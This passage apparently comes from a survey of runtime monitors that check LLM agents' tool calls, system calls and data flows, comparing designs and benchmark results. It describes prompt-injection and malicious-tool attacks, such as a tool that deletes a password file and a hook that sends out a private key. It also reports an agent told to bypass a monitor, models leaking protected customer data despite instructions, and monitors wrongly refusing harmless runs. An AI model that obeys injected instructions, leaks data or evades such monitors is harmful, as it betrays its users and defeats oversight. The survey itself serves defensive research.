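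Most of the monitors described so far sit at the tool boundary, where they receive the tool's name and declared arguments. Santos-Grueiro's scripted tests with LangChain show what such a monitor can miss. COMMITGATE checked each call at the tool boundary, and the ticket service then checked it again. The first check refused six unauthorised attempts, and the service refused three more that the first check had not stopped. In one, the owner had withdrawn approval after the first check. Another targeted a different ticket through a tool that nobody had configured for approval. The third went straight to the service, bypassing the tool boundary.

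A tool can also do more than its description covers. In *AgentBouncer*, Joos and Pradel (2026) give an agent a tool called `validate_patch`, which checks that a code change is well formed. The tool performs the check, then deletes a system file that holds group passwords. The call has harmless arguments and returns the expected answer, so a monitor at the tool boundary has no reason to block it.

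The deletion is visible to the operating system, because every program must make a system call to open a file, start another program or use the network, whatever the tool's stated purpose. AgentBouncer intercepts these calls before the system carries them out. In this example it blocked only the deletion, and the agent finished its task. An older defence that monitors events and reacts afterwards killed the right program, but only after the file had been deleted.

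The weakness of checking at the system call level is that a call doesn't indicate its purpose. `validate_patch` and a legitimate clean-up script delete files with the same request, so a monitor at this level has to infer what the deletion is for. Three recent designs do this in different ways.

### Asking a model about each system call

AgentBouncer handles routine requests with a fixed list of 60 permissions, such as reading shared libraries. A language model judges the rest, using the user's task, the tool call and the agent's stated reason for the call to assess whether the request is safe and whether the task needs it. When the need is less obvious, approval requires more confidence that the request is safe.

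Joos and Pradel tested AgentBouncer with 85 harmful goals, including stealing data and opening a back door. They delivered each goal in four ways: through an injected instruction, a malicious tool, a planted script and a poisoned code repository. AgentBouncer reduced the number of successful attacks from 338 out of 340 without a defence to 36. The agent solved 72.94% of its ordinary coding tasks with AgentBouncer and 71.47% without it.

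AgentBouncer caused only 0.25% of harmless tool calls to fail. That figure leaves out some wrongful refusals, since a tool can often continue after AgentBouncer denies one of its requests. AgentBouncer also added 47 seconds and about a third of a cent to each task. The delay is tolerable for a coding job that runs unattended, but long for a person waiting for the result.

Two features of AgentBouncer's design conflict with the reasons for checking at action time. First, it stores each decision and reuses it until the task ends, on the assumption that a safe action stays safe. If an owner withdraws permission halfway through, the stored decision will not change. Saltzer and Schroeder warned about reusing decisions in this way. Second, the model that judges requests also reads the agent's explanation, which an attacker may have shaped. Conflux ignores such explanations for that reason.

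### Inferring actions from system calls

Tether, whose policy proofs were discussed in the last section, uses fixed rules, whereas AgentBouncer uses a model. It runs each command on a disposable copy of the file system and records the command's system calls. From these it infers simpler actions, such as copying or uploading a file. If the rules allow the actions, Tether applies the changes to the real files. Otherwise it discards them. A proxy holds each network request until the rules allow it.

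*Tether* illustrates this with an agent that uploads a status report to GitHub. The report is public, so Tether allows the upload. The agent then copies a confidential inventory over the report and runs the upload command again. Tether now treats the report as confidential and blocks the upload. The two commands are identical, so a monitor that examined each command by itself would have to allow both or block both.

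The evaluation replayed recorded runs from two benchmarks of coding and system administration. Tether blocked all 344 attacks within its scope and wrongly refused 74 of 1,590 harmless runs, or 4.7%. Fifty of those 74 involved unrequested edits to protected files, and seven involved undeclared websites, so a cautious operator might want to know about these 57 anyway. The other 17 resulted from Tether's design. When a command searches every file on a machine for a word, it also opens the secret ones, and Tether then treats the agent as having read them.

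Auto Mode, a Claude Code feature that has a model review commands, blocked 315 of the 344 attacks and refused 155 of the harmless runs. When given Tether's policy to read, it refused 55 harmless runs, fewer than Tether did, but blocked only 307 attacks.

The perfect score needs some qualification. The researchers left out runs with background processes or database queries, which Tether can block outright but can't yet see inside. They also refined the policy by trying it on benchmark runs, so the test does not show how well a policy written in advance would do. Finally, 28.2% of the runs in one benchmark and 22.1% in the other depended on the meaning of what the agent wrote, which no record of system calls would reveal. An example is a malicious edit to a file the agent was allowed to edit.

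In an adversarial test, an agent instructed to bypass Tether succeeded in 40% of attempts against an early version, partly because the system-call tracing missed some ways of linking files. After two rounds of repairs, none of its attempts succeeded on ten tasks. The tracing also slowed the experiments significantly, but *Tether* gives no figure for the delay.

### Waiting until the effect is irreversible

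AgentBouncer must judge a system call when it occurs, which is sometimes too early to tell whether the call is harmful. *KAIROS* (Hempel, Loose and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that follows a web guide to set up a code repository. The guide tells it to install a hook, a small script that runs whenever somebody commits code. Many projects use hooks, so refusing them all would disrupt normal work. The hook in the guide tries to send the user's private key to an attacker, but nothing reveals this until it runs.

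The Kairos monitor can therefore release an effect, refuse it, or defer the decision. The agent works inside a virtual machine. When Kairos defers a file change, it applies the change to a copy that only the agent can see. When it defers an outgoing request, it holds the request and gives the agent a stand-in reply. The agent continues working, and Kairos decides before anything leaves the machine. In the example, the agent's next commit runs the hook, which tries to send the key, and Kairos discards the hook. Kairos cannot defer some requests, because the agent needs the real reply to continue.

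A written policy decides most cases. It releases an effect if the values that control the effect, such as a recipient or a web address, match values from a trusted source, and if the data is allowed to go to that destination. The policy defers the other cases to a language model, which decides them by comparing them with the user's task but cannot overturn the policy's refusals.

With GPT-4.1 as the agent on AgentDojo, Kairos cut successful attacks from 47.0% to 2.7%. The agent completed 85.1% of ordinary tasks, compared with 82.7% without a defence. When Hempel and colleagues switched off deferral, so that Kairos refused every doubtful effect instead of waiting for more evidence, about as many attacks succeeded as before, but the agent completed only 42.7% of ordinary tasks. The policy therefore provided nearly all the security, while deferral and the model that judged the additional evidence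 accounted for about half of the completed tasks.

Waiting worked less well on AgentDyn, a benchmark whose tasks require the agent to discover its next steps as it goes. Kairos cut successful attacks from 37.8% to 1.7%, but the share of user tasks completed during attacks fell from 55.5% to 37.1%. Later steps often depended on something Kairos was holding. Tasks that continued past one held effect succeeded at 90% of their usual rate, and tasks that continued past two or more succeeded at 62%. Against an attacker that rewrote its injections after each failure, 8.8% of attacks succeeded. Most of the successful attacks targeted users who had told the agent to follow the instructions in a document, and the judging model then took those instructions as the user's own wishes.

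None of these experiments tested monitoring from the operating system. The benchmarks simulate their tools in memory and have no real files or network traffic to intercept, so Hempel and colleagues gave Kairos the tool calls directly. They also specified whether each tool's effect was reversible and which argument held the destination. The deployed monitor would have only file operations and web requests to work from, and would presumably have to defer more often. The comparison with Progent, a monitor at the tool boundary, has the same limitation. On AgentDojo, Progent let through 11.5% of attacks, and 78.2% of ordinary tasks were completed. Both monitors checked tool calls in this comparison, so the difference in results comes from their rules and from deferral.

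Hempel and colleagues measured delay on the real boundary, where Kairos added about 1.9 milliseconds to each file operation and 1.15 milliseconds to each web request. These figures exclude the judging model's processing time. The judging model used 17.7% more tokens on ordinary runs and 33.6% more during attacks.

Deferral also means that the approval behind a request can become outdated, which these tests could not detect. While Kairos holds a request, it gathers more information about what the agent is doing, but the approval gets older and conditions outside the virtual machine keep changing. Its policy does not include checking with another service whether the approval is still valid.

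### Three places for the monitor

| Place | What the monitor sees | What it has to infer or learn from elsewhere | How an effect can escape it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool boundary | The tool's name and declared arguments | What the tool really does, and whether outside facts have changed | Through a script, a direct request or a tool that misbehaves |
| Operating system | Every file operation and network connection | What each one is for, and whether a remote approval still holds | By looking like permitted work |
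| Service that makes the change | The exact change and its own current records | Who influenced the agent, and approvals held by other services | By happening somewhere else, such as on the user's own machine |

The right place for the check depends on the action's effect. When an agent closes a ticket, the ticket service is the only one of the three that can compare the current version with the approved one and make the change in the same step. Deleting a file on a developer's laptop involves no such service, so the operating system is the last place to stop it. A message that might disclose a secret has to be checked before it leaves, as with Dina's statement.

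A check at the service also needs the cooperation of whoever runs the service. Santos-Grueiro could modify his test services, and connecting each single-service system took around 100 lines of code on top of a shared base. A company whose agents use other firms' software often cannot change those services. Many web services accept a condition such as "only if the record is still at version 7", which catches a changed record but, as the ticket tests showed, not a withdrawn approval. For services it cannot change, the company has to recheck as late as it can, at the tool boundary or the edge of the machine, and accept that an approval may still lapse while the request is on its way.

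## Experiments on what counts as authority for a call

Wherever a monitor sits, it must check each call against some form of authority. Conflux uses the permissions of everyone who influenced the call, and some other designs also accept a person's consent. Researchers have also tried written rules, the user's request, a contract compiled from that request, and authority that passes from one step of the work to the next.

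A monitor's results are useful only when compared with others from the same test, because the same monitor can score very differently in two tests. Progent, the rule-based monitor that Shi and colleagues published in 2025, let through 11.5% of AgentDojo attacks when Hempel and colleagues tested it. *APEX* (2026), which describes a newer monitor, reports 0.64% for Progent on AgentDojo. The two tests used different models as the agent, and with no defence 47.0% of attacks succeeded in one and 17.0% in the other.

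### Rules and contracts fixed in advance

Progent refuses any call that its written rules do not permit, so somebody has to work out which calls a task will need.

For each request, APEX uses a language model to compile a contract from the user's words and a trusted register of tools. This happens before the agent reads any outside content, so nothing in an email or web page can widen the contract. The contract lists the effects the user has authorised and, for each argument, where the value may come from. The agent can still choose its own steps.

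Suppose a user asks an agent to pay the largest invoice in a spreadsheet. The contract would permit the payment and require the account number to come from the row with the largest amount. When the agent proposes the payment, ordinary code finds that row in the recorded tool result and compares its account number with the one in the payment. An attacker could not redirect the payment by adding a note that recommends a different account, but could do so by changing the account number in that row, because the user asked the agent to rely on it. For requests that need more judgement, such as sending the report most relevant to a meeting, code lists the candidates that the contract allows and a model picks one.

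APEX also replaces some untrusted text that the task does not need, such as a stray account number, with random tokens. If a token appears in a proposed call, the agent must have taken that value from a source the contract did not endorse, so APEX blocks the call.

The researchers ran Progent and APEX on the same tasks, with DeepSeek-V4-Flash as the agent. They used AgentDojo and part of Agent Security Bench (ASB), where the attacker's tools sit alongside the ones the task needs.

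| Monitor | AgentDojo: ordinary tasks completed | AgentDojo: attacks that succeeded | ASB: ordinary tasks completed | ASB: attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.66% | 17.01% | 88.24% | 59.80% |
| Progent | 87.63% | 0.64% | 52.94% | 14.26% |
| APEX | 86.60% | 0.00% | 90.20% | 0.00% |

With Progent, the agent lost almost none of the ordinary tasks on AgentDojo but more than a third of them on ASB, perhaps because Progent's rules left out calls that those tasks needed. The APEX paper set up both monitors, so its results are weaker evidence about Progent than about APEX. The paper also tested APEX on four more benchmarks, which cover MCP servers and packaged agent skills. No attack succeeded on three of them, and 0.56% succeeded on the fourth.

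The contract check and the traps stopped different attacks. On ASB, 57.60% of attacks succeeded without the contract check and none succeeded without the traps. On MCPTox, a benchmark of poisoned tool descriptions, 4.15% succeeded without the contract check and 6.45% without the traps.

These completion rates do not show how often APEX refused a legitimate call, because the agent can recover from a refusal. APEX either rebuilds the call from values it has already verified or gives the rest of the task to a fresh agent that has not read the suspect text. With recovery switched off, the share of user tasks completed during attacks fell from 85.05% to 62.20% on ASB and from 75.52% to 48.15% on MCPTox.

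Fixing the contract early is a problem when a request depends on content the agent has not yet read. If a user asks an agent to carry out the to-do list in an email, nobody knows which effects to authorise until the agent has opened the email. *APEX* acknowledges that its contracts cannot fully express such requests, and proposes asking the user to approve any change in what the email may authorise.

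### A model that fills the gaps

Li, Cao and Xiao (2026), in *ToolFence*, also compile the user's request in advance, but their monitor can add permissions later. Each permission covers a tool, an effect, a stage of the task and a number of uses. It also specifies where each argument must come from. A sensitive value has to match the request or a trusted record exactly, or appear in the output of a named tool. Other values are left to the agent. Ordinary code then applies this rule:

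permit = right stage ∧ right tool and effect ∧ acceptable argument values ∧ uses remaining > 0

If the user asks the agent to pay $100 to BillPay, the monitor permits one such payment. It blocks an injected instruction to pay $100 to Mallory because the recipient is wrong, even though the tool and the amount are right. It also blocks a second payment to BillPay because the first used up the permission.

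When no permission covers a proposed call, a separate language model reviews it. If the model approves, the monitor adds a permission for that task, and the agent has to propose the call again and pass the ordinary check. The design therefore relies on a model's judgement both to compile the request and to fill gaps in the permissions. Li and colleagues used GPT-4.1-mini for both.

They also tried the simpler arrangement in which a model judges every call against the request. The table gives results on ASB with Llama 3.3 70B as the agent and all tasks under attack.

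| Monitor | User tasks completed | Attacks that succeeded | Model reviews per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40.1% | 45.4% | 0.0 |
| A model judges every call | 42.0% | 7.0% | 2.8 |
| ToolFence | 44.3% | 5.1% | 0.9 |
| ToolFence without argument checks | 45.0% | 24.0% | 0.7 |
| ToolFence without added permissions | 35.8% | 4.8% | 0.0 |

Having a model judge every call worked nearly as well as ToolFence, and a gap of two percentage points on one benchmark is weak evidence that ToolFence is more effective. ToolFence was clearly faster, though. Tasks took 1.8 times as long as with no defence, compared with 3.6 times when a model judged every call. ToolFence saves part of that time by reusing earlier reviews. It stores the general form of a permission that the reviewer has approved and accepts the same form in later sessions, with new values. This halved the number of reviews without letting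 in more attacks, although a mistaken approval could presumably be reused too.

With Qwen3-max as the agent, ToolFence reduced the attack success rate on AgentDojo from 21.2% to zero, while the completion rate for ordinary tasks fell from 66.3% to 64.3%. It was much less effective on AgentLAB, reducing the attack success rate from 76.3% to 29.4%. In AgentLAB, an attacker spreads instructions over several records so that the harmful step looks like a necessary part of the job. Li and colleagues explain that the reviewer may approve an overly broad permission when the attack makes it look necessary.

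A direct test of wrongful refusals used 227 legitimate proposals and 285 unauthorised ones, excluding 39 that contained model errors. ToolFence accepted all the legitimate proposals and five of the unauthorised ones. It refused so many unauthorised proposals largely because the test set included added proposals that used a permission at the wrong stage or after it had run out. The checks on stage and number of uses accounted for 226 of the 280 refusals, and before those two checks the monitor still accepted 81% of the unauthorised proposals. Although ToolFence accepted every legitimate proposal, the agent in this test, the small model Qwen3-8B, completed only about 40% of ordinary tasks.

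### Authority carried from step to step

A long task changes as the agent works, and calls that are each permitted can lead well beyond what the user asked for. Zhang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Runtime Authorization Consistency Checking for MCP-based Agentic Workflows*, call this authorisation drift. In their example, Alice asks an assistant to find free slots in her calendar, without reading her email or contacting anyone. The assistant reads the calendar, searches her email for context, decides that two meetings conflict and sends a message to reschedule one. Ordinary access control would permit every step, because the assistant has standing access to her calendar and email.

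Their monitor, RAC, starts from a structured grant. Each accepted step passes on what remains of the grant, and the monitor can narrow it but never widen it:

authority after a step = authority before it ∩ what may follow that step

A call must pass ordinary access control, use only resources that come from the grant or from a verified earlier result, and stay within the authority it inherits. In the example, the calendar reading supports a search for free slots but gives no authority to open email, so RAC blocks the email search. Later steps cannot build on a refused step. The design trusts the program that runs the workflow, the organisation's tool descriptions, and the grant itself.

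Zhang and colleagues wrote 1,248 test workflows, of which 1,008 contained a step that the monitor should refuse. RAC missed none of these steps, while the best simpler monitor, which checked a list of tools and the resources used so far, missed 509. Since the researchers derived the correct answers from the same rules that RAC enforces, its perfect score mainly shows that the code follows the specification.

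Zhang and colleagues' test on 300 workflows planned by a language model is more informative, because the model had no information about RAC or the kinds of drift. RAC blocked 207 of the 223 bad steps it reached, and the best simpler monitor blocked 163 of 237. Neither refused any legitimate step it reached. The test counted only decisions whose right answer was clear from the tool calls, so it leaves out the harder judgements about purpose. It also replayed written plans, so it can't show whether an agent would have found another way to finish after a refusal.

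RAC also requires each step to follow from a single earlier one. It would block an agent from combining two reports in one summary, even if the user had authorised the agent to read both.

In *Runtime Authorization of Self-Generated Subgoals in Long-Horizon Tool-Using AI Agents*, Zhu and Wang (2026) check changes of plan as well as calls. The user or a trusted policy service approves a structured contract for the whole task, which covers permitted sequences of effects, forbidden states, resources and outstanding duties. When the agent proposes, replaces or delegates a subgoal, it must show that the new plan stays within the contract. Its own account of its goals does not count as authority. The monitor checks again before each effect.

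The smallest example is a pair of runs that end in the same call. In one, the agent selects an unreviewed version of some software, records a review of it, and directs production traffic to it. In the other, it skips the review. Every call in both runs is on the list of permitted actions. A monitor that checks only the last call must allow it in both runs or block it in both, so it either lets unreviewed software into production or blocks a reviewed release. To distinguish the runs, the monitor must have a record of what the agent did earlier.

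Zhu and Wang built 48 such pairs, each with a proper run and one that drifts outside the contract, and gave several monitors different amounts of information.

| What the monitor checks | Drifting runs it stopped | Drifting runs that reached a forbidden state |
|---|---|---|
| Each call against a list | 4 of 48 | 33 of 48 |
| Each call and its declared purpose | 9 of 48 | 33 of 48 |
| The history and the full planned sequence | 37 of 48 | 0 of 48 |
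| All of that, plus resources, freshness and how subgoals combine | 48 of 48 | 0 of 48 |

Every monitor let all 48 proper runs finish. Adding the declared purpose of a call helped very little, which is a reason for caution about any monitor that relies on the agent's explanation. With the history, the monitor kept the agent out of every forbidden state. The 11 drifting runs that still got past it broke the contract in other ways, including five that used an out-of-date authorisation.

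The researchers wrote the runs, and no language model chose any of the actions. The counts show what each kind of information makes it possible to detect, but not how often real agents drift.

The method also requires a lot of computation when an agent combines subgoals, because the monitor checks every order in which their effects could occur. Two subgoals with five effects each can interleave in 252 ways, and three with four effects each in 34,650. Zhu and Wang's software examines at most 4,096 orders and withholds permission if a plan has more, even if the plan is harmless.

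### Letting tool output inform the agent

If a user asks an agent to send the quarterly report to Alice, the agent has to search for the file first. The search result might also contain a request to send a copy to an outsider. *When Tool Outputs Become Commands* (2026) describes SARA, a monitor that lets the agent use the file's name but gives the request no authority.

SARA first turns the user's request into a contract of permitted operations and targets. A separate model, which isn't given the user's goal, then checks whether each tool result proposes an action. SARA treats an email address in a contact list as data, but records the same address as a proposed recipient if it appears in the sentence "forward the report to this address". This doesn't mark the text as malicious, since a website may legitimately instruct an agent to enter a code.

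Once any tool result contains a proposed action, SARA reviews every later call that has a real side effect. The call must fit the user's request, depend on earlier steps that SARA allowed and that succeeded, and have a proper source for each argument. An address that first appeared as a proposed recipient needs support from the user's request, even if the agent later finds the address in a document.

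With GPT-4o-mini as the agent, SARA reduced the attack success rate from 15.79% to 0.06% on AgentDojo and from 16.07% to 0.17% on AgentDyn. With Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, the rate fell from 33.28% to 0.62% on AgentDojo and from 30.91% to 0.63% on AgentDyn. During attacks, the agents completed at least as many user tasks with SARA as without it. Both models are old, but the AgentDyn results are encouraging because blocking all outside influence would make many of its tasks impossible.

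SARA lets calls go ahead without the full review until the separate model reports a proposed action. An attacker may therefore avoid the review by hiding an instruction from that model, or by supplying a false fact instead of an instruction. For example, if the user asks the agent to pay a bill and the bill is a forgery with the wrong account number, the number looks like ordinary data.

AIRGuard, the monitor by Qin and colleagues, applies the same separation to every call that has a side effect. For example, the agent may not send reports to a web address just because a document labels it an "audit" endpoint. For sensitive actions, AIRGuard also estimates the risk. If the estimate is high, it can ask the user, run a script in isolation or block the action, but a low estimate does not permit an action outside the task's authority. AIRGuard also keeps a history of the agent's actions, so it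 can detect when the agent reads a secret and later contacts an outside server.

AIRGuard reduced the number of successful attacks on AgentTrap, a benchmark of 91 attacks that use malicious skills and helper files. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the agent, 33 attacks succeeded without a defence and five succeeded with AIRGuard. With Claude Haiku 4.5, the number fell from 19 to three. On the 50 harmless tasks in another benchmark, DTAP-150, Haiku completed 38 with AIRGuard, compared with 26 and 21 with the rival monitors ARGUS and MELON. Putting AIRGuard's policy in the agent's prompt, with no software to enforce it, helped only modestly.

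### Estimating what the user wanted

Software can check whether a call conforms to a rule, and repeating the check gives the same answer. It is harder to establish what the user wanted, because people rarely write down everything they mean. A model's judgement of the user's intent is an estimate, even when the monitor returns it as a plain "allow". This is a serious objection to designs that let such a judgement authorise a call.

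The ToolFence experiment gives a rough test of how useful a model's estimates of the permissions a task needs are. When Li and colleagues removed the model that adds permissions, the attack success rate fell by only 0.3 percentage points, while the task completion rate fell by 8.5, so the estimates were well worth using on that benchmark. They were much less reliable on AgentLAB, where the attacker had tried to make the harmful step look like something the user needed, which suggests that a model's estimates are probably least reliable when someone is trying to mislead it.

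Benchmarks also make estimates look more certain than they are, because each task has a result that its designers count as correct, and a model scores well by matching it. A real user who asks an agent to "sort out the invoices" may have several things in mind, or may not have decided what they want. None of these experiments included asking users whether the monitor's interpretation matched what they meant.

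APEX reduces the danger by making its main estimate before the agent has read anything an attacker wrote. The model can still misread an ambiguous request, but an attacker can't cause that mistake. AIRGuard's risk estimate can add restrictions but can't grant authority, although a person or system still has to work out what authority the task implies. SARA is more exposed because it judges whether a call fits the user's goal during the task, when the agent may already have read an attacker's text.

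RAC and the method of Zhu and Wang avoid the problem by starting from a structured grant or contract, which is also why their results can be so clean. They can show that the agent stayed within the grant, but somebody still had to turn the user's request into that grant. If Alice would have let the assistant read one email about a meeting but the grant forbids all email, the monitor will correctly refuse and Alice will not get what she wanted. An organisation can write the grant for routine work such as refunds once and correct it over time, but for an unusual request a person has to write a new grant or let a model draft it, and the model's draft is again an estimate.

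Conformity can also fail to protect the user. All five unauthorised proposals that ToolFence accepted came from one task, in which the user's request gave the attacker's account number as a new landlord's. The number matched the request exactly, so the proposals satisfied the rule. No check on where a value came from can distinguish an account the user chose from one an attacker talked the user into giving.

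## Experiments on who may see the data

Authority to send a message does not settle who may see its contents, and Conflux leaves the rule for that to the organisation. A simple one gives each item a set of permitted readers. If a value *v* draws on items d₁ to dₙ, and R(d) is the set of people who may read *d*, then only people who may read every item may receive the value:

R(v) = R(d₁) ∩ … ∩ R(dₙ)

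The monitor permits the call only if R(v) contains the call's whole audience, which is everyone who would see the result.

Suppose Ava asks an agent whether the contract of a customer, Carla, covers a recent repair. Only Ava and Ben may read Ben's repair log, and only Ava and Carla may read the contract. The table shows who may receive a message, depending on what it draws on.

| The message draws on | Ava | Ben | Carla | A channel with all three |
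|---|---|---|---|---|
| The repair log | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| The contract | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Both | Yes | No | No | No |

This rule resembles the intersection rule for authorisation, but it depends on who may read an item instead of who wrote it, and the two groups can differ completely. Anyone may read a public web page, so the page doesn't shrink the audience, although its unknown author would stop most actions. Ava's confidential notes do shrink the audience, although her authorship would stop few actions.

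Redaction can turn one refused message into several permitted ones. Suppose the agent's draft says that a seal failed twice, that the contract covers seals until March, and that the repair is therefore free. Ava may see the whole draft. Ben may see only the statement about the seal, and Carla only the one about the contract. The conclusion draws on both the log and the contract, so Carla may not see it, even though it is the part she needs. Someone entitled to release information from the log would have to approve telling her that the repair is free.

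If a model reads both the contract and the log before writing Carla's version, the log may influence its wording even if none of the log's contents appear. It is safer to build her version from passages whose sources are known, or to give a fresh model only the contract.

### Answers in a shared channel

Many systems check permissions only when the agent retrieves a document. *When AI Agents Serve Shared Workspaces, Authorization Must Follow the Audience* (Kolhe, 2026) repeats a scenario from the OpenID Foundation in which a chief financial officer puts an agent in a Slack channel, where it uses the officer's credentials. When a junior analyst asks about the quarter's compensation budget, the agent retrieves files that include executive salaries. The check passes because the officer may read those files, and everyone in the channel learns the chief executive's salary.

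Checking the analyst's permissions instead of the officer's would have prevented this leak. It would not have helped if the officer had asked the question in the channel, because the officer could read every source but the answer would still have reached people who could not.

Kolhe, who works for Okta, an identity company that sells products of this kind, proposes working out which material every member of the channel may read and giving the agent credentials for only that material. The model then cannot reveal a salary it never received. But this also rules out some useful work. The officer might want the agent to read the salaries and post only a total that everyone may see, which requires a release step after the reading.

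A check at dispatch is still necessary when retrieval is limited. Somebody may join the channel after the agent has fetched the files, and the agent may still have material in its context from an earlier private conversation. New members can often read old messages, so the audience for a post may include people who haven't joined yet.

The audience for data can also include software. Kolhe describes a flaw in Anthropic's server for connecting agents to Slack. When an agent posted a link, Slack's preview software visited the address and so sent any data in the link to an outside server. In a case at Salesforce, a domain on the list of trusted destinations had expired and could be registered for $5. A monitor that compared the destination with the list would have found a match, even though the domain no longer identified a trusted recipient.

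### A permitted call with forbidden contents

An agent may have permission to read some data and to call a tool, but not to put that data in that call. In *The Claws in Plain Sight*, Dong, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested whether models follow this kind of restriction. They gave each model an invented customer's age, gender, income bracket and occupation, and asked it to prepare a tool call for a product offer. The benchmark's policy prohibited all four details in that call. In most sessions, untrusted text alongside the task claimed that the details were required, and the tool call had fields that could hold them.

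The researchers varied how insistent the untrusted text was and how clearly the instructions stated the policy. They ran 24 sessions with each of five models and counted a session as a leak if any of the four details appeared in the call's arguments.

| What the instructions told the model | All sessions that leaked | Two DeepSeek models | Three Claude models |
|---|---|---|---|
| No restriction | 20 of 30 | 12 of 12 | 8 of 18 |
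| Share as little as possible | 18 of 30 | 9 of 12 | 9 of 18 |
| Do not send these four details | 14 of 30 | 5 of 12 | 9 of 18 |
| The same, and the policy outranks other text | 8 of 30 | 0 of 12 | 8 of 18 |

Clearer instructions eliminated the leaks from the DeepSeek models but made almost no difference to the Claude models (Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, all since superseded). In total, 60 of 120 sessions leaked, including 40 of the 90 in which the model had received a restriction. Sessions that leaked revealed an average of 3.25 of the four details.

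These figures come from one task, with one session for each combination of conditions, so they are a poor basis for ranking models. Haiku had the lowest rate, with leaks in 5 of 24 sessions, but the software could read the arguments in only 14 of its responses and counted the other ten as not leaking. No call ran, but the experiment shows that models propose such disclosures despite clear instructions, and a monitor has to deal with those proposals.

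In the 26 sessions where the DeepSeek models leaked data, the text never matched the study's patterns for a model admitting that it was making an exception. Reading the model's explanation would therefore not have been a reliable way to catch the leaks.

Dong and colleagues therefore propose a monitor that examines the arguments after the model has written them and before the tool runs. For each protected value, it checks whether this item, from this source, may go to this destination, in this field, for this purpose. Reader sets alone can't express the purpose condition. A lender may see a customer's income to arrange a loan, for example, but not to choose which advertisements to send.

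The monitor takes the destination from the tool's registration and the purpose from the active task, so the model can't change either through its arguments. The monitor rejects unknown tools and unexpected fields, then searches every argument, including nested ones, for protected values. It also recognises the results of registered calculations. If software converts an income of $175,000 into the label "premium", and that label is allowed for financing but not marketing, the monitor blocks it in a marketing call.

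The monitor has five possible responses, and if several values need different responses, the strictest applies:

1. Block the call.
2. Ask a person to confirm it.
3. Transform the value into a permitted form.
4. Remove the value.
5. Permit the call.

After removing or transforming a value, the monitor checks that the call still fits the tool's specification. A confirmation applies to a digest of the complete call, so changing any argument invalidates it. The main version only blocks or permits calls. This is probably the easiest design to verify, but it blocks the whole offer when deleting an age might have been enough.

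The researchers have barely tested this monitor. They replayed calls based on 12 of the existing sessions, and the monitor blocked all 12 calls that copied the whole profile. In a second test, which covered only occupation, it blocked all nine prohibited calls and allowed all three authorised ones. This confirms that the code follows its rules when it has complete labels. The monitor would miss a paraphrase, such as "a teacher near retirement" in place of an occupation and an age.

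Dong and colleagues also tested whether data can influence a call without being copied into it. They varied only the customer's income, told two DeepSeek models not to use it, and checked whether the product tier changed. The models offered the "standard" tier in all 60 calls. When the policy allowed income to determine the tier, both models followed the rule in all 30 calls, so the test could detect such an effect. Comparing whole calls instead of only the tier would have wrongly suggested that income had an influence, because 58 of 60 pairs with different incomes differed in some way. All 120 pairs with the same income also differed.

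### Data passed between agents

Disclosure can also happen inside a system, when one agent hands work to another. In *When Agents Talk, Secrets Travel*, Ogundoyin and Ikram (2026) ran 485 scenarios from business, finance, healthcare and law with different arrangements of agents. They started with two agents, then added others without permission to see the protected value.

Without any attack, the value reached at least one added agent in 35.3% to 49.9% of scenarios, depending on the arrangement. Adding agents hardly changed the share of scenarios with any unauthorised disclosure, which stayed between 60.6% and 62.8% across all tests, but it increased the number of places a leaked value could go. These figures may overstate the harm in practice, since an organisation that adds a coordinator might well give it permission to see what it coordinates.

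The software connecting the agents greatly affected how often the value reached other agents. In one hierarchical arrangement, it reached an added agent in 49.9% of scenarios with LangGraph and 24.7% with AutoGen. When the value had to pass through an intermediate agent, the rate was 60.3% with LangGraph and 2.8% with AutoGen. Ogundoyin and Ikram suggest that LangGraph's shared state keeps earlier information available to later agents, whereas in AutoGen each agent has to repeat it. An organisation therefore can't work out who will receive a value just from a diagram of its agents.

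Their remedy, RECONS, intercepts messages and other events before they reach the next agent or tool. It detects protected values, decides which ones the recipient may have, and transforms the rest. It replaces an account number with an encrypted number in the same format, replaces a name with a consistent pseudonym, and rewrites sensitive prose. If none of these works, it deletes the value. The table shows results on 405 scenarios set aside for testing.

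| Treatment | Forbidden disclosures that remained | Authorised disclosures preserved |
|---|---|---|
| Presidio, an open tool that detects personal data | 35.5% | 34.7% |
| Delete every detected value | 28.3% | 20.5% |
| RECONS | 29.25% | 94.1% |
| RECONS with a fixed list of permitted fields | 29.81% | 100% |

With no treatment, 96.7% of forbidden disclosures remained. RECONS removed about as many as deleting everything it detected did, and kept far more of the information recipients were allowed to have. However, only 10 of the 405 scenarios contained any such information, so the second column rests on very little evidence. The paper also reports that 0% of authorised disclosures were preserved with no treatment, which is hard to reconcile with its definition of the measure, because a system that changes nothing should preserve them all.

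The system in the last row uses the same software but ignores who the recipient is, and it did almost as well, which is awkward for the paper's main argument. Most of the improvement over deleting everything seems to come from knowing which fields anyone may receive. The recipient probably matters more in organisations where colleagues have different access to many shared documents, as in the Slack example, but this test had few such cases.

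Detecting values was a much bigger problem than deciding who could receive them. Of the 10,116 forbidden disclosures that remained, 95.5% involved a value that RECONS had not detected. It missed far more information expressed in prose, such as a diagnosis or a legal strategy, than names and account numbers. Rewriting was also difficult. Changing "pending harassment lawsuit" to "pending legal matter" still revealed too much, according to the model that checked the results. Some rewrites even contained the original value, so the researchers added a search for exact copies.

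RECONS was weakest on tool calls, where 43.9% of forbidden disclosures in arguments remained after treatment, the highest rate for any channel. It can identify the recipient of a message between agents or of a read from shared memory, but not of a tool's arguments, so it falls back on the fixed list for those. A monitor at the tool boundary could do better if each tool were registered with its destination, as in the design by Dong and colleagues.

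Both designs protect only the data they can recognise in finished text. Reader sets avoid this limit because the monitor records what went into a value and doesn't need to interpret the result. However, an agent that has read one confidential page may be unable to tell most people anything, even if the page had no effect on its answer. This happened in *Tether* when a search opened every file on a machine. A practical system might track sources for the most sensitive documents and rely on recognition for the rest.

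RECONS also reports an early test of a rule that withheld a value from a permitted recipient if that recipient could pass it on to someone without permission. The rule was too cautious, as it would have blocked 14 of 17 authorised disclosures. If the set of permitted readers stayed attached to the value, a monitor could allow the first message and check the next one when an agent tried to send it.

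### Separate scores for disclosures and actions

*AgentSecBench* (Alpay and Alpay, 2026) scores disclosures and forbidden actions separately, because a defence may stop one and do nothing about the other. In the disclosure test, the model receives another customer's record containing a secret marker, and fails if it repeats the marker. In the action test, one tool's output contains an instruction to use a different tool that the user has not allowed, and the model fails if it names the forbidden action. Each defence had 16 runs of each test.

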